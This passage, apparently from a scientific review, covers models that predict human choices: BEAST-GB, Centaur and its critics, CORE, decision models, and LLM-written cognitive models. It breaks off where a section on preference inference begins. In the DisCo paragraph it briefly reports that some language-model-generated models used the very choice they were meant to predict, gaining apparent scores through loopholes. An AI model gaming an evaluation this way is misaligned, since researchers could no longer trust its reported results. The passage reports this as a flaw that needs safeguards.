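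Plonsky and colleagues tested BEAST-GB on the same 9,831 choices13k problems that Peterson and colleagues had used, and compared it with the context-dependent network.

| Model | Share of training data | MSE × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| BEAST-GB | 2% (176 problems) | 1.11 |
| Context-dependent network | 100% (about 9,000 problems) | 1.13 |
| BEAST-GB | 100% | 0.84 |
| BEAST-GB without BEAST's prediction | 100% | 0.86 |
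| BEAST-GB without the psychological features | 100% | 0.88 |
| BEAST-GB without either | 100% | 0.92 |

BEAST-GB trained on 176 problems was slightly more accurate than the network trained on about 9,000. This is strong evidence that theory can replace a large amount of data when the new problems and participants come from the same source as the training data.

With the full data set, theory explains less of BEAST-GB's lead. The algorithm still scored 0.92 without BEAST's prediction and the psychological features, so about three quarters of its lead over the network must come from other sources, such as boosted trees and simple features like the difference in expected value. Removing only BEAST's prediction made no significant difference, whereas in CPC18, which had only 210 training problems, it more than doubled the error.

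The psychological features still improved accuracy significantly with all the data. Removing them along with BEAST's prediction raised the error by 0.07. Sampling noise alone probably contributes about 0.7 to every score in the table, so including both may have removed about a third of the error that a model could avoid.

For a harder test, Plonsky and colleagues used HAB22, a collection of 15 experiments from seven papers that He, Analytis and Bhatia had assembled to compare theories of choice. It contains 1,565 problems. In each, people choose once, without feedback, between gambles with at most two outcomes, and in many problems one gamble has a much higher expected value. The researchers measured completeness, on which a perfect model, whose only error comes from sampling noise, scores 100 percent.

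| Model | Completeness on HAB22 |
|---|---|
| BEAST, with its original parameters | 36% |
| Best of 53 other theories, a version of cumulative prospect theory | 93.8% |
| BEAST-GB | 94.8% |

BEAST weights expected value heavily, but people in many of these experiments responded to it only weakly. As a result, prospect theory predicted their choices far better than BEAST did, reversing the ranking from the competitions. The comparison gave prospect theory an advantage, because He and colleagues had fitted the 53 theories to individual participants in these experiments, while BEAST kept its parameters from CPC15. Still, it shows that winning a competition does not ensure that a theory will predict other experiments accurately.

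BEAST-GB did well because BEAST still ranked the problems in roughly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.82 between its predictions and the observed choice rates. Ranking the problems well is enough when the predictions are used as a feature, but a prior also needs roughly correct choice rates.

Plonsky and colleagues then trained BEAST-GB on 14 of the experiments and used it to predict the 15th, repeating this for each experiment in turn. Its average completeness was 85.3 percent, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points between experiments. Most of its accuracy therefore carried over to experiments it had not seen, although its completeness was nearly 10 points lower than when it was trained on data from the same experiments. The 15 experiments came from seven papers, so at least nine shared a paper with another experiment. BEAST-GB often had training data from the same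 researchers, which made the test less demanding.

Some problems appeared in more than one experiment, so models could be compared with a simple method that predicts people's choices in one experiment from the choices others made on the same problem in another. BEAST-GB's error on these problems was 1.23, about 10 percent lower than the simple method's. None of the 53 other theories beat the simple method. BEAST-GB did better partly because a model can average out noise by learning from many problems, whereas an observed choice rate includes the sampling noise of one group.

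BEAST-GB had been trained on other people's answers to these problems, so the comparison tests transfer to new participants and conditions but not to new gambles. Its completeness on these problems was 91.6 percent, higher than the 85.3 percent average for whole experiments, which also included gambles that were not in its training data.

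## Language models fine-tuned on many psychology experiments

BEAST-GB takes payoffs and probabilities as input, so it can predict only choices between gambles. Psychologists also study how people learn, remember, explore and plan, but few of those tasks have a theory as accurate as BEAST from which to build a prior. A language model can replace the theory because it accepts any task described in words and has already learned a good deal about people from their writing.

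### Text instead of a theory

A researcher can use a large language model to predict choices by writing an experiment out as a transcript. The transcript contains the instructions, the options and everything the participant has seen and chosen so far, and stops just before the next keypress. The model then predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), and the probabilities it gives to the possible keys are its predicted choice rates.

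Researchers then fine-tune the language model on human choices, as they do after pretraining a network on a cognitive model. Anyone can check the initial predictions of a network pretrained on BEAST by running BEAST. A language model's prior covers almost every task, but nobody can write it down, and it may include the published results of the experiment the model is supposed to predict.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built Centaur by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B, Meta's language model with 70 billion parameters. Their training data, Psych-101, consists of transcripts of 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. It includes choices13k and CPC18, tests of memory and categorization, and games in which people learn which slot machine pays best. In one transcript, lottery N offers an 80 percent chance of 4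 points, lottery U offers 3 points for sure, and the participant presses U.

Fine-tuning gives the model the whole transcript, including the instructions, but adjusts it only for errors in predicting the participant's responses, such as the U.

Binz and colleagues left all of Llama's own weights unchanged and trained small additions to them, called low-rank adapters. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, the fine-tuned model uses

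W + B·A

where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. A matrix with 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns has 64 million entries. Centaur's adapters have a rank of 8, so for a matrix of that size B would have 8 columns and A would have 8 rows, which makes 128,000 entries in total. Over the whole model, the adapters add 0.15 percent to the number of parameters. Training took about five days on a single graphics processor. Adapters this small limit how the fine-tuned model can differ from the original, so they help to preserve the prior, as the tiny learning rate did for Bourgin and colleagues' network.

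### Centaur's tests

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90 percent of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. They then tested it on experiments outside Psych-101. The table shows the negative log-likelihood per response. The figures for guessing are calculated from the number of options.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Task-specific cognitive models | Guessing |
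|---|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 | – |
| New cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| New task structure | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 1.10 |
| New domain | 1.65 | 1.92 | – | – |

A score of 0.44 means Centaur typically gave about 64 percent probability to the person's choice, compared with 57 percent for the cognitive models. Centaur beat them in all but one of the experiments. Even without fine-tuning, Llama did almost as well as the cognitive models, so text alone seems to be about as good a source of prior knowledge as the theories psychologists designed for each task.

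For the new cover story, the researchers took a learning task that appears in Psych-101 as a search for treasure by spaceship, and replaced the spaceships with magic carpets. For the new structure, they used a game with three slot machines, whereas the closest games in Psych-101 have two. The new domain was logical reasoning, with questions based on a law school admission test. There was no cognitive model to compare Centaur with in that domain, because it is unclear how such a model could apply anything from the training data to it.

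Centaur's advantage over the cognitive models is less impressive than it looks. In the game with three machines, the cognitive model was only slightly better than guessing, so beating it is not much of an achievement. Psychologists usually fit a cognitive model to each person and test it on that person's other choices. In these tests, the cognitive models had to predict people they had not been fitted to, while Centaur could pick up each person's habits from the transcript. CORE, a model built from principles of memory and learning, outpredicts Centaur, so these cognitive models are not the best that theory can do. Centaur's improvement over Llama is better evidence that the human data helped, because both models read the same transcripts.

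Centaur can also help to find a theory's mistakes through scientific regret minimization, without the large data set that the method normally needs. Binz and colleagues tried this on the task with two products and four experts, which had fewer than 100 participants. The language model DeepSeek-R1 had generated a rule in which people count the positive ratings and let the best expert break ties. That rule scored 181.7 on the Akaike information criterion, where lower is better, and Centaur scored 72.5. In every choice that Centaur predicted and the rule missed, the participant had picked the product with fewer positive ratings but the support of a better expert. When the researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two considerations, the score fell to 71.7.

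### The shortcut objection

A transcript contains the participant's earlier choices, and people tend to repeat their previous choice, as they did on about 85 percent of trials in Erev and colleagues' experiments. On such data, a model that always gave repetition an 85 percent probability would have a log loss of about 0.42, compared with 0.69 for guessing, without using any information about the gambles.

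Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, argue that much of Centaur's advantage comes from regularities of this kind. They found that Centaur beat the task-specific models even when the transcript didn't describe the task, and that it did poorly on other tasks when they removed the earlier choices. If they are right, Centaur would be little help in predicting someone's first choice or how people would respond to a change in the task.

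Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the transcripts of the four tasks that Centaur predicts best. With only the keypresses left in the transcripts, Centaur still beat the cognitive models on two of the four tasks. It beat them on all four without the instructions, and also when given a false instruction to always output J. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial cues and does not really understand instructions.

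The keypress result is hard to dismiss. The other two are easier to explain, because those transcripts still contained what the participants saw and the feedback they received. A person who read the instruction about J and then saw the participant repeatedly press something else would also stop expecting J. Centaur did significantly worse with every altered transcript than with the original, so it made some use of what Liu and Ding removed.

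A model can also predict people's choices well but fail to behave like them when it has to make the choices itself. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a game in which one slot machine pays 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, until the two swap after 50 trials. A model that predicts that people will repeat their last choice will be right on most trials, because people mostly stay with one machine and switch only once they notice the change. But if the same model plays the game, with its own past choices as input, it tends to stay with its first machine forever.

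Centaur had a milder version of this fault. It predicted choices in the game better than Llama did, but when it played by itself, it adapted less to the swap and in some runs never switched. The choices it predicted came from a simulated learner, so this part of the study doesn't compare Centaur with people directly. Namazova and colleagues also used the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people must work out a sorting rule from feedback and notice when it changes. This test was not in Centaur's training data, and a model designed for the test predicted people's choices better than Centaur did and behaved more like them.

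Their third task, the horizon task, was in the training data. The experimenter makes people's first four choices between two slot machines, and people then make either one or six free choices. With six, they are more willing to try the machine they know less about, since they can still use what they learn. Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as a task-specific model did, but it did not show this effect when it made its own choices. Binz and colleagues had reported that, in their simulations of the same task, Centaur earned an average reward of 54.1, close to people's 52.8, and sought out the less familiar machine to a similar degree. The two studies measured exploration differently, which may explain some of the disagreement. Binz and colleagues estimated how large a bonus each player gave to the less familiar machine, while Namazova and colleagues compared how often players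 chose the better machine with one free choice and with six.

Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, object that Centaur has none of the basic limits of human cognition. In their example, reported in lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh, Centaur can remember lists of up to 64 items perfectly, and when it fails, it forgets the whole list. Its reaction times were also unlike people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. Bowers and colleagues add that even a successful prediction need not explain anything. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, similarly argue that Centaur leads towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. Forecasters can do without an explanation, but the memory example matters to them too, because it shows how far Centaur's behaviour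 can depart from people's outside the range of its training data.

### Removing one kind of information at a time

In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) separated the content of transcripts from their layout, which neither Xie and Zhu nor Liu and Ding did. Oh and Gobet fine-tuned smaller language models on Psych-101 and divided each transcript into instructions, stimuli, feedback and past choices. They then removed information in stages from 27 experiments, while the other two pairs each examined only four.

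They measured how much of the model's advantage over guessing survived. With k options, guessing has a negative log-likelihood (NLL) of ln k, so the share retained is

R = (ln k − NLL with the altered transcript) / (ln k − NLL with the original)

Suppose there are two options, so guessing scores 0.693, and a model scores 0.44 with the original transcript and 0.48 without the instructions. The model has retained (0.693 − 0.48) / (0.693 − 0.44), or 84 percent, of its improvement over guessing. A negative R means the model does worse than guessing.

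| Transcript | Average share retained |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 |
| Instructions removed | 0.84 |
| Stimuli and feedback replaced with placeholders | −0.12 |
| Past choices only | −0.26 |

The placeholders were phrases such as "some points" or "a shape". They kept the layout of each trial but removed its content, and the researchers also cut the instructions to a bare list of the allowed responses. This stage accounts for 75.7 percent of the total loss, compared with 12.5 percent for removing the instructions and 11.7 percent for removing the layout. (The paper's abstract describes the 75.7 percent as a share of the learned information. By the formula above, masking the content destroyed all of it.)

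The result rules out the strongest form of the objection, that the model predicts from past choices alone. It also agrees with some of the critics' findings. Instructions matter little, as Liu and Ding reported, and Xie and Zhu's result held on the two sequential tasks from their study that Oh and Gobet included. In a few tasks, but not most, the choices have such strong patterns that a model can predict them well without knowing the task.

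The test has two limitations. Oh and Gobet ran it on eight of their own models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and not on Centaur. Also, a score worse than guessing doesn't mean that past choices contain no information, because the models had never seen transcripts full of placeholders and made confident mistakes on them. A model trained on past choices alone would learn to do at least as well as guessing.

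In another test, Oh and Gobet shuffled the order of earlier trials. This hardly changed the fine-tuned models' predictions in an experiment where people picked the odd one out from sets of three unrelated objects, since the order of the sets carried no information. It did change the predictions in an experiment where people chose between earlier and later payments, and each offer depended on their previous answer. The models had apparently learned when order matters, although the test covered only one experiment of each kind.

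*Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues, 2026) compares Centaur with Llama on nine published experiments in which programmers read code and, for example, worked out its output or rated its readability. Centaur predicted people's responses more closely, even though nothing in Psych-101 resembles these tasks. It also relied less than Llama on earlier trials and responses and gained more from information about the task, the opposite of what we would expect if the shortcut objection were right.

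None of this resolves the criticism from Namazova and colleagues, because a model can make close use of the stimuli and feedback and still diverge from human behaviour when the only past choices it has are its own.

### How large the model needs to be

Oh and Gobet trained fourteen models with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters. On new participants in familiar experiments, size made little difference. Fine-tuning improved the scores of their eight main models by 0.188 on average, while going from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters added another 0.019.

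A small model can make up for its size with higher-rank adapters, which have more trainable parameters, so the size of the smallest model that can match Centaur depends on adapter rank. Oh and Gobet's reproduction of the 70-billion-parameter Centaur scored 0.524.

| Adapter rank | Smallest model that matched the 70B Centaur |
|---|---|
| 4 | 8 billion parameters |
| 8 (as in Centaur) | 3 billion |
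| 16 | 1.7 billion |
| 32 or more | 0.6 billion |

A Llama model with 1 billion parameters also matched Centaur at a rank of 64. The comparison slightly favours the small models, because Centaur stores its original weights at lower precision.

More data of the same kind would not help much either. For the largest model, successive doublings of the number of participants improved the score by 0.016, 0.013, 0.009 and 0.008. The researchers always kept all 160 experiments in the training data, so they did not measure how much adding more kinds of experiment would help.

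Model size mattered much more on unfamiliar experiments. Oh and Gobet tested the same eight models on 18 experiments from Psych-201, a larger successor to Psych-101. Their scores ranged from 0.788 to 1.033, compared with 0.509 to 0.537 on Psych-101. The largest model in each family was clearly the best, and the gains from size showed no sign of levelling off. Only three of the fourteen fine-tuned models predicted the unfamiliar experiments better than a 14-billion-parameter model without fine-tuning.

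The prior from BEAST had a similar effect when Thomas and colleagues tested the context-dependent network. It helped the network predict laboratory choices but not the online choices it had trained on. With enough human data, the starting point matters only for tasks unlike those in the data. A larger language model seems to be a better starting point, and anyone predicting behaviour in a new kind of task should not judge a model by its score on familiar ones.

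### Assistants are worse models of people

Most people use language models that have been through post-training, which turns a base model (one trained only to predict text) into an assistant that follows instructions or reasons step by step. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested how post-training affects predictions of human behaviour. They used the full Psych-201, which contains 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people and covers more ages, countries and kinds of experiment than Psych-101.

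Base models predicted people better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. The researchers express the gap as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

| Type of post-training | Average loss of fit to human responses (d) |
|---|---|
| Following instructions | 0.11 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.14 |
| Processing images | 0.07 |

Researchers conventionally call a d of 0.2 small, so these effects are modest, but they have grown with successive Qwen models. For the instruction-following versions, d was 0.02 in the second generation, 0.04 in version 2.5, 0.13 in the third generation and 0.16 in version 3.5. The base models kept getting better at predicting people over the same period.

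Post-trained models picked the most common human response less often than base models did, so overconfidence alone does not explain the gap between them. The gap was largest in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models learn people's habits and biases from text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them.

Many researchers try to make assistants more human by describing a person for them to imitate. Binz and colleagues gave the models each participant's age, gender, nationality, education and other details, where available. The effect on predictions of that person's responses was between −0.02 and 0.02, so the descriptions were practically useless for predicting individuals. They may still help a model reproduce differences within a population, as earlier studies found.

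Post-training can also improve predictions of human behavior. Centaur's fine-tuning, which is a form of post-training, improved the fit by an average d of 0.28 (standard error 0.10) on Psych-201 tasks that were new to the model. The effect depends on whether training rewards the correct answer or the answer people gave.

### Decision models

A newer kind of model gives probabilities without writing any text. According to *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026), Jev, made by TypeSafe AI, answers questions about a described situation with a choice from a set of options, a score on a scale or the probability that a statement is true. Developers call such systems decision models, or System One models, after the psychological term for fast, intuitive thinking. They built these models for practical uses such as sorting customer requests, but forecasting choice rates also requires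 a probability for each option.

*Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared ten decision models with eight language models in three settings. The first was a survey that asked American households how they would change their spending if their earnings rose or fell by 10 percent. The second was a set of five economic games, such as dividing money with a stranger. The third was an experiment in which applicants to a call centre chose between two jobs, for example $19 an hour in an office or $16.50 an hour with the option to work from home.

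The researchers scored both the spread of answers and how typical they were. For typicality, they drew one answer from the model and one from a person and measured how often the model's answer was the more common one among people. This measure rewards a model for always giving the most common answer. Suppose 50 percent of people choose A, 30 percent choose B and 20 percent choose C. A model that always says A scores 50 percent, while people compared with other people score only 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 31 percent. In the economic games, several language models scored higher on this measure than people did.

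The four decision models that lead on general benchmarks matched the spread of human answers better than the language models in all three settings. In the spending survey, most language models matched it worse than an even split across the seven answers would have. On typicality, the two groups scored about the same in the survey, and the language models scored higher in the games. In the job experiment, how often the decision models chose the flexible job changed gradually with the wage gap, as it did for people, whereas the language models switched abruptly from one job to the other.

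Some applicants in the job experiment also chose at random. The original paper estimated their share at 25 to 30 percent, close to the 27.6 percent that Thomas and colleagues estimated for online workers choosing between gambles. Saxena and colleagues removed the effect of this inattention from the curves before comparing them. Nearly all the models had inattention rates below 10 percent, so anyone using them to forecast raw choice rates would need to know the human rate and add the missing inattention back.

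Some of the decision models' advantage may come from how the researchers collected answers. They read probabilities directly from the decision models but asked the language models for one answer at a time. The human data were also public before the developers trained the models, so some models' training data may have included the results.

*S1CogBench* (Hou, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison, using 24 cognitive tasks. Hou read probabilities from both the language model Qwen3.5-4B and Intern-Decision, a version of Qwen fine-tuned to make decisions. Intern-Decision scored better on all nine tests of predicting human responses, so training a model to make decisions can bring it closer to people even when answers are collected the same way. There was little difference in speed, however. Producing a single token took at most about 2 percent longer than a direct decision. Saxena and colleagues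 found Jev 10 to 100 times faster than language models, but Hou's timings suggest that such differences arise mainly because language models write long answers.

Hou also tested Minitaur, a smaller, 8-billion-parameter relative of Centaur that Binz fine-tuned on Psych-101. The table compares its negative log-likelihood with those of Jev and Nox, the open decision model that did best overall.

| Task | Guessing | Minitaur | Nox | Jev | Task-specific reference |
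|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon task | 0.693 | 0.409 | 0.408 | 0.414 | 0.400 |
| Wisconsin Card Sorting Test | 1.386 | 1.344 | 1.552 | 1.543 | 0.840 |
| Choice between options with several attributes | 0.693 | 0.722 | 0.366 | 0.329 | 0.192 |

Training on human choices gave Minitaur no general advantage. It predicted the third task worse than guessing would, although Psych-101 contains a task of this type. This may be partly because Hou's transcripts are formatted differently from those in Psych-101. A task-specific reference was the most accurate in all three tasks, by a wide margin in card sorting. The references for the first two tasks were models fitted to participants other than those they predicted, so the comparison was fair in that respect.

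The models scored well on the horizon task but again failed to respond to the horizon. With six choices left instead of one, people chose the less familiar machine 10 percentage points more often. The models predicted changes of between −0.5 and 2.6 points, even though they were given those same people's choice histories. Namazova and colleagues had found the effect missing when Centaur played by itself, without human choices as input.

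Models that performed a task well also did not always predict people well, and vice versa. Nox sorted 32 percent of cards correctly, compared with 50 percent for people. This was the highest score of any open model, yet Nox predicted people's choices worse than guessing. Minitaur predicted people's choices best of the open models, but when it played a game in which the better of two slot machines changed from time to time, it chose the same machine on all 800 trials.

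## A model built from principles of memory and learning

A model that chooses the same slot machine on all 800 trials, as Minitaur did, does not behave like a person, however well it predicts people's next choices. Researchers can find such failures by running the model through the whole experiment in place of a participant, giving it the instructions and then the result of each choice it makes. They then run the original study's analysis on the simulated choices and check for the effect found in people. Palminteri, Wyart and Koechlin (2017) call a model's ability to reproduce such an effect its generative performance, and they use simulations to falsify models that cannot do so.

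### Why a good prediction score is not enough

Suppose people try the less familiar of two slot machines 45 percent of the time when they have one choice left, and 55 percent of the time when they have six. A large experiment would easily detect that difference. A model that predicts 50 percent in both cases misses the effect, but its negative log-likelihood is only 0.005 per choice worse than a perfect model's. Centaur's lead over Llama on familiar experiments was 0.14, which is 28 times as large. A model can therefore improve its score far more by picking up people's habits than by reproducing the effect the experiment was designed to measure.

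A model that predicts human choices well can also simulate them poorly when the only past choices it can use are its own, as Namazova and colleagues found with Centaur. In the grant proposal *Modeling the Integrated minD At Scale*, Binz (2026) expects the gap between prediction and simulation to widen as models become more flexible.

Simulation is also more useful for diagnosis. *Designing optimal behavioral experiments using machine learning* recommends it alongside statistical model comparison, because if a simulated model doesn't produce an effect, that can be a reason to reject a particular mechanism in it. Forecasters need both tests, because a model can produce an effect in the right direction but get its size badly wrong.

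### How CORE works

Binz and Schulz (2026), in *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, used both tests on CORE (Contextual Retrieval and Encoding). They assembled it from principles that psychologists had mostly studied separately. CORE has 452,608 parameters, compared with Centaur's 70 billion, and it learns only from transcripts of experiments. It processes a transcript as follows:

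1. Software converts the text into phonemes, the speech sounds that make up words. Each phoneme has a learned list of 128 numbers, and each response button has a symbol of its own.
2. The phonemes pass through an associative memory, a grid of numbers that links "keys" to contents. The memory is empty at the start of every session.
3. For each phoneme, the memory retrieves what it holds under the current key and compares this with the actual input. It stores only the difference, which is the prediction error.
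4. The current input also determines how strongly the memory stores the error, how much old content it forgets and what it retrieves next.
5. Six layers of such memories, with four in each layer, repeat these steps. Each layer adds what it retrieves to its input, so the later layers receive each phoneme together with some of its context. The last layer's output becomes a probability for each button through a softmax rule.

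If we simplify CORE by giving each memory a single learning rate β and a single forgetting factor α, the update has the form

H_t = α_t·H_{t−1} + β_t·(x_t − x̂_t)·k_tᵀ

Here H is the memory, x is the input, k is the key and x̂ is what the memory returns for that key. Multiplying H by another vector, the query, gives the memory's output. In the full model, each of a memory's 32 features has its own learning rate and forgetting factor.

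For example, let the input be (1, 0) for a win and (0, 1) for a loss. Slot machine F has the key (1, 0), and β is 0.5. After the first win the memory is

0.5 × (1, 0) × (1, 0)ᵀ = a grid with rows (0.5, 0) and (0, 0)

so it now returns (0.5, 0) for machine F. The table continues the example, with no forgetting (α = 1) until a new game begins with machine J, whose key is (0, 1).

| Event | Prediction | Error | Content under F afterwards |
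|---|---|---|---|
| F wins | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
| F wins again | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) | (0.75, 0) |
| F loses | (0.75, 0) | (−0.75, 1) | (0.375, 0.5) |
| New game with α = 0.2, and J wins | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.075, 0.1) |

The second win changes the memory less than the first because it is less surprising. The loss adds a new association and weakens the old one. At the start of the new game, the memory keeps only a fifth of what it held about F and stores (0.5, 0) under J. CORE itself updates the memory at every phoneme, so even slight forgetting adds up. With α at 0.99, 37 percent of an association remains after 100 phonemes.

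Binz and Schulz also fitted four reduced versions of CORE. The first had a single layer, and the second had no forgetting. The third used Hebbian learning, which stores the whole input instead of the error, so it would store the second win in the example above as strongly as the first. The fourth took fragments of written words as input instead of phonemes.

### Prediction scores

The data came from a new transcription of Psych-201, limited to experiments in which people pressed buttons. Binz and Schulz fitted CORE to 7,036,442 choices from 137 experiments and tested it on another 597,873 choices. The table shows the negative log-likelihood. The Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, had the same number of layers and features as CORE and learned from the same experiments.

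| Model | Total on the test choices | Average per choice |
|---|---|---|
| CORE | 262,572 | 0.44 |
| Matched Transformer | 329,043 | 0.55 |
| Centaur | 389,151 | 0.65 |

CORE typically gave 64 percent probability to the choice a person made, compared with 58 percent for the Transformer and 52 percent for Centaur.

The comparison with the Transformer is fairer, and it suggests that CORE's structure helps a small model learn from these data. However, the Transformer took word fragments as input rather than phonemes, so some of the difference may come from the input. Binz and Schulz trained each model only once, but a gap of 0.11 is probably too large to be due to the random starting weights.

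The comparison with Centaur is much less informative because Binz and Schulz do not report refitting Centaur on the new data. According to Binz and colleagues, Centaur was trained on only the part of Psych-201 that was already in Psych-101, and in a different transcript format. Some of the experiments in the test were therefore new to Centaur, while CORE had trained on other people's choices in every study.

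That difference alone could explain Centaur's deficit of 0.21. The smaller models that Oh and Gobet fine-tuned on Psych-101 scored at least 0.25 worse on unfamiliar experiments than on familiar ones, though the unfamiliar ones may have been harder to predict. Centaur may have had an advantage on other parts of the test, since its training data could have included some of the test sessions. To find out whether CORE's structure is better than a language model's pretraining, someone would have to fine-tune a language model on CORE's training transcripts and test both models on the same sessions.

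Binz and Schulz held out up to 100 sessions from each study, but never a whole study. The scores therefore measure how well CORE predicts new sessions of familiar experiments, not how well it transfers to new tasks. A language model may have the advantage on new tasks because it has already learned what the words in the instructions mean.

### Reproducing known effects

For the simulation test, AI agents wrote a simulator for each experiment and a script to check for the main effects reported in the original paper. Binz and Schulz excluded effects that CORE could not show, such as differences in reaction time or between age groups. They also dropped any effect that the script did not find in the original human data, which guards against faulty scripts. This left 67 effects from 47 experiments. CORE reproduced 50 of these effects (75 percent).

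Even a perfect model would miss a few effects by chance, as would a new group of people. If each simulation had a 90 percent chance of detecting a real effect, a perfect model would reproduce about 60 of the 67. But CORE had trained on human choices from these same studies, so reproducing their effects was easier than forecasting the outcome of a new experiment, though harder than predicting the next choice.

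The failures include effects in risky choice, planning and tasks that require knowledge from outside the experiment. Binz and Schulz attribute the planning failures to the lack of a planning mechanism. Similar explanations seem likely for the others. CORE can only write to memory and retrieve from it, whereas valuing a gamble involves combining amounts with probabilities. It also receives "eighty percent" as sounds and must learn the phrase's meaning from the transcripts. Its training data include choices between gambles from Plonsky and colleagues' work, so a lack of examples does not fully explain its failures in risky choice. BEAST remains the more promising source of a prior for predicting choices between gambles.

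### Theories written by language models

CORE is a single model for many tasks. A language model can instead write a separate cognitive model for each task, as short computer code that a psychologist can read. Rmus, Jagadish and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Computational Cognitive Models using Large Language Models*, call their version GeCCo. They give a language model a description of the task, some participants' choices and a simple code template, and it proposes three cognitive models. Ordinary software fits these models to other participants' choices. The language model is then given the best model so far and proposes new ones, for ten rounds in total.

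Rmus and colleagues scored the results with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which resembles the Akaike criterion but has a penalty that grows with the number of choices. They also compared the results with Centaur's using negative log-likelihood (NLL). Lower values are better on both measures.

| Task | BIC, best published model | BIC, GeCCo | NLL, GeCCo | NLL, Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
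| Choice between options with several features | 51.97 | 39.40 | 15.08 | 15.41 |
| Learning from rewards | 85.24 | 77.97 | 26.17 | 53.58 |
| Two-step planning | 437.38 | 432.47 | 214.10 | 206.00 |
| Learning with working memory | 275.2 | 267.25 | 120.67 | 127.44 |

GeCCo's models had a lower BIC than the published ones in all four tasks, although the difference in planning was not significant. The differences from Centaur were significant only in the two learning tasks. The comparison with Centaur probably favours GeCCo, because GeCCo's models appear to have been scored on the same people their parameters were fitted to, while Centaur had to infer each person's habits from the transcript.

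The model for the first task is readable code that adds up an option's features, each multiplied by its reliability and by a discount that grows from one feature to the next. If the discount factor is 1, every feature counts according to its reliability, and if it is 0, only the first feature counts. Changing this one number therefore moves the model between two strategies that psychologists had described separately, whereas the published model needs four weights. In simulations by Rmus and colleagues, the models' choices resembled people's, including in how often they agreed with each strategy.

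Readable code can still be wrong. In *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026) ran GeCCo five times on each of three tasks. For each task, only three of the five final models were valid. Some of the others used the choice they were supposed to predict, and some had errors in their scoring code. Their own system, DisCo, rejects models that use the choice being predicted and removes redundant parameters. When they switched off both safeguards in one version of the planning task, the average BIC fell from 221 to 158, an apparent improvement that probably came from models that exploited loopholes.

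DisCo also tests whether a published theory is a good starting point for the search. The table shows the BIC for participants left out of the search.

| Task | Published theory | Search starting from the theory | Search starting from a minimal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 255.2 | 221.3 | 240.5 |
| Learning | 76.1 | 74.5 | 70.6 |
| Memory | 61.8 | 56.0 | 52.0 |

Starting the search from a published theory helped in the planning task but led to worse models in the other two tasks. In the published theory for the learning task, people learn at different rates from good and bad surprises. In the best model DisCo found, people have one learning rate and gradually forget the value of options they stop choosing. GeCCo's model for learning from rewards also includes this kind of forgetting. A search that starts from the published theory may not easily move away from that theory's assumptions,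 much like a network with a very strong prior.

Language models can also replace human participants during theory development. Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, had AI agents design experiments, collect simulated choices from Centaur and rewrite whichever of two competing theories did worse. After 25 rounds, the researchers tested the two final theories on ten experiments with real people. The better theory had an MSE of 0.021, compared with 0.110 and 0.161 for the two simple starting rules. Theories developed with human participants had an MSE of 0.018, but they were developed using choices from the same ten experiments.

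Centaur could be useful here despite its failures in other simulations because it only had to show which theory was closer to human behaviour. The task also avoided Centaur's known weaknesses because it resembled one in the training data and gave participants no feedback, so earlier choices did not affect later ones. Jagadish and colleagues recommend switching to human participants when the theories' predictions become similar or the experiments become less like Centaur's training data.

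### Structure compared with pretrained weights

CORE's structure stays fixed however much data the model receives, like the formulas that Peterson and colleagues built into their networks for gambles. Fine-tuning, by contrast, can overwrite pretrained weights. CORE's assumptions are looser than those formulas, though, because it learns from data what to store, retrieve and forget.

CORE also cannot have been trained on online reports of an experiment's results, as a language model may have been. Researchers can follow CORE's learning rate and forgetting factor through an experiment, whereas Oh and Gobet write that models like Centaur "posit no architecture, commit to no mechanism". Binz and Schulz followed both quantities in 17 experiments made up of several games. They report signs of Bayesian learning, in which people learn less from each observation as they become more certain, and of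 event segmentation, in which people divide experience into separate episodes. But they acknowledge that only CORE's principles are interpretable, since no theory explains how it calculates its keys, learning rates and forgetting factors.

Pretrained weights supply the knowledge of words, numbers and everyday life that CORE lacks. The two kinds of prior are compatible, and Binz proposes adding human-like memory, learning rules and planning to Transformers. To find out whether such a hybrid transfers better than either approach alone, researchers would need to train all three on the same studies and test them on studies completely excluded from training.

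## Inferring preferences from choices: the method and what has been proved

An observer can use a choice model in reverse by looking for the reward functions under which the model would have predicted a person's choices. Most of the proofs in this area concern how inaccurate the inferred reward functions can be when the model is wrong.

### From a choice model to an inferred preference

The human model supplies P(a | s, R), the probability that a person with reward function R takes action a in situation s. When an observer sees several choices, the likelihood of R is the product of their probabilities:

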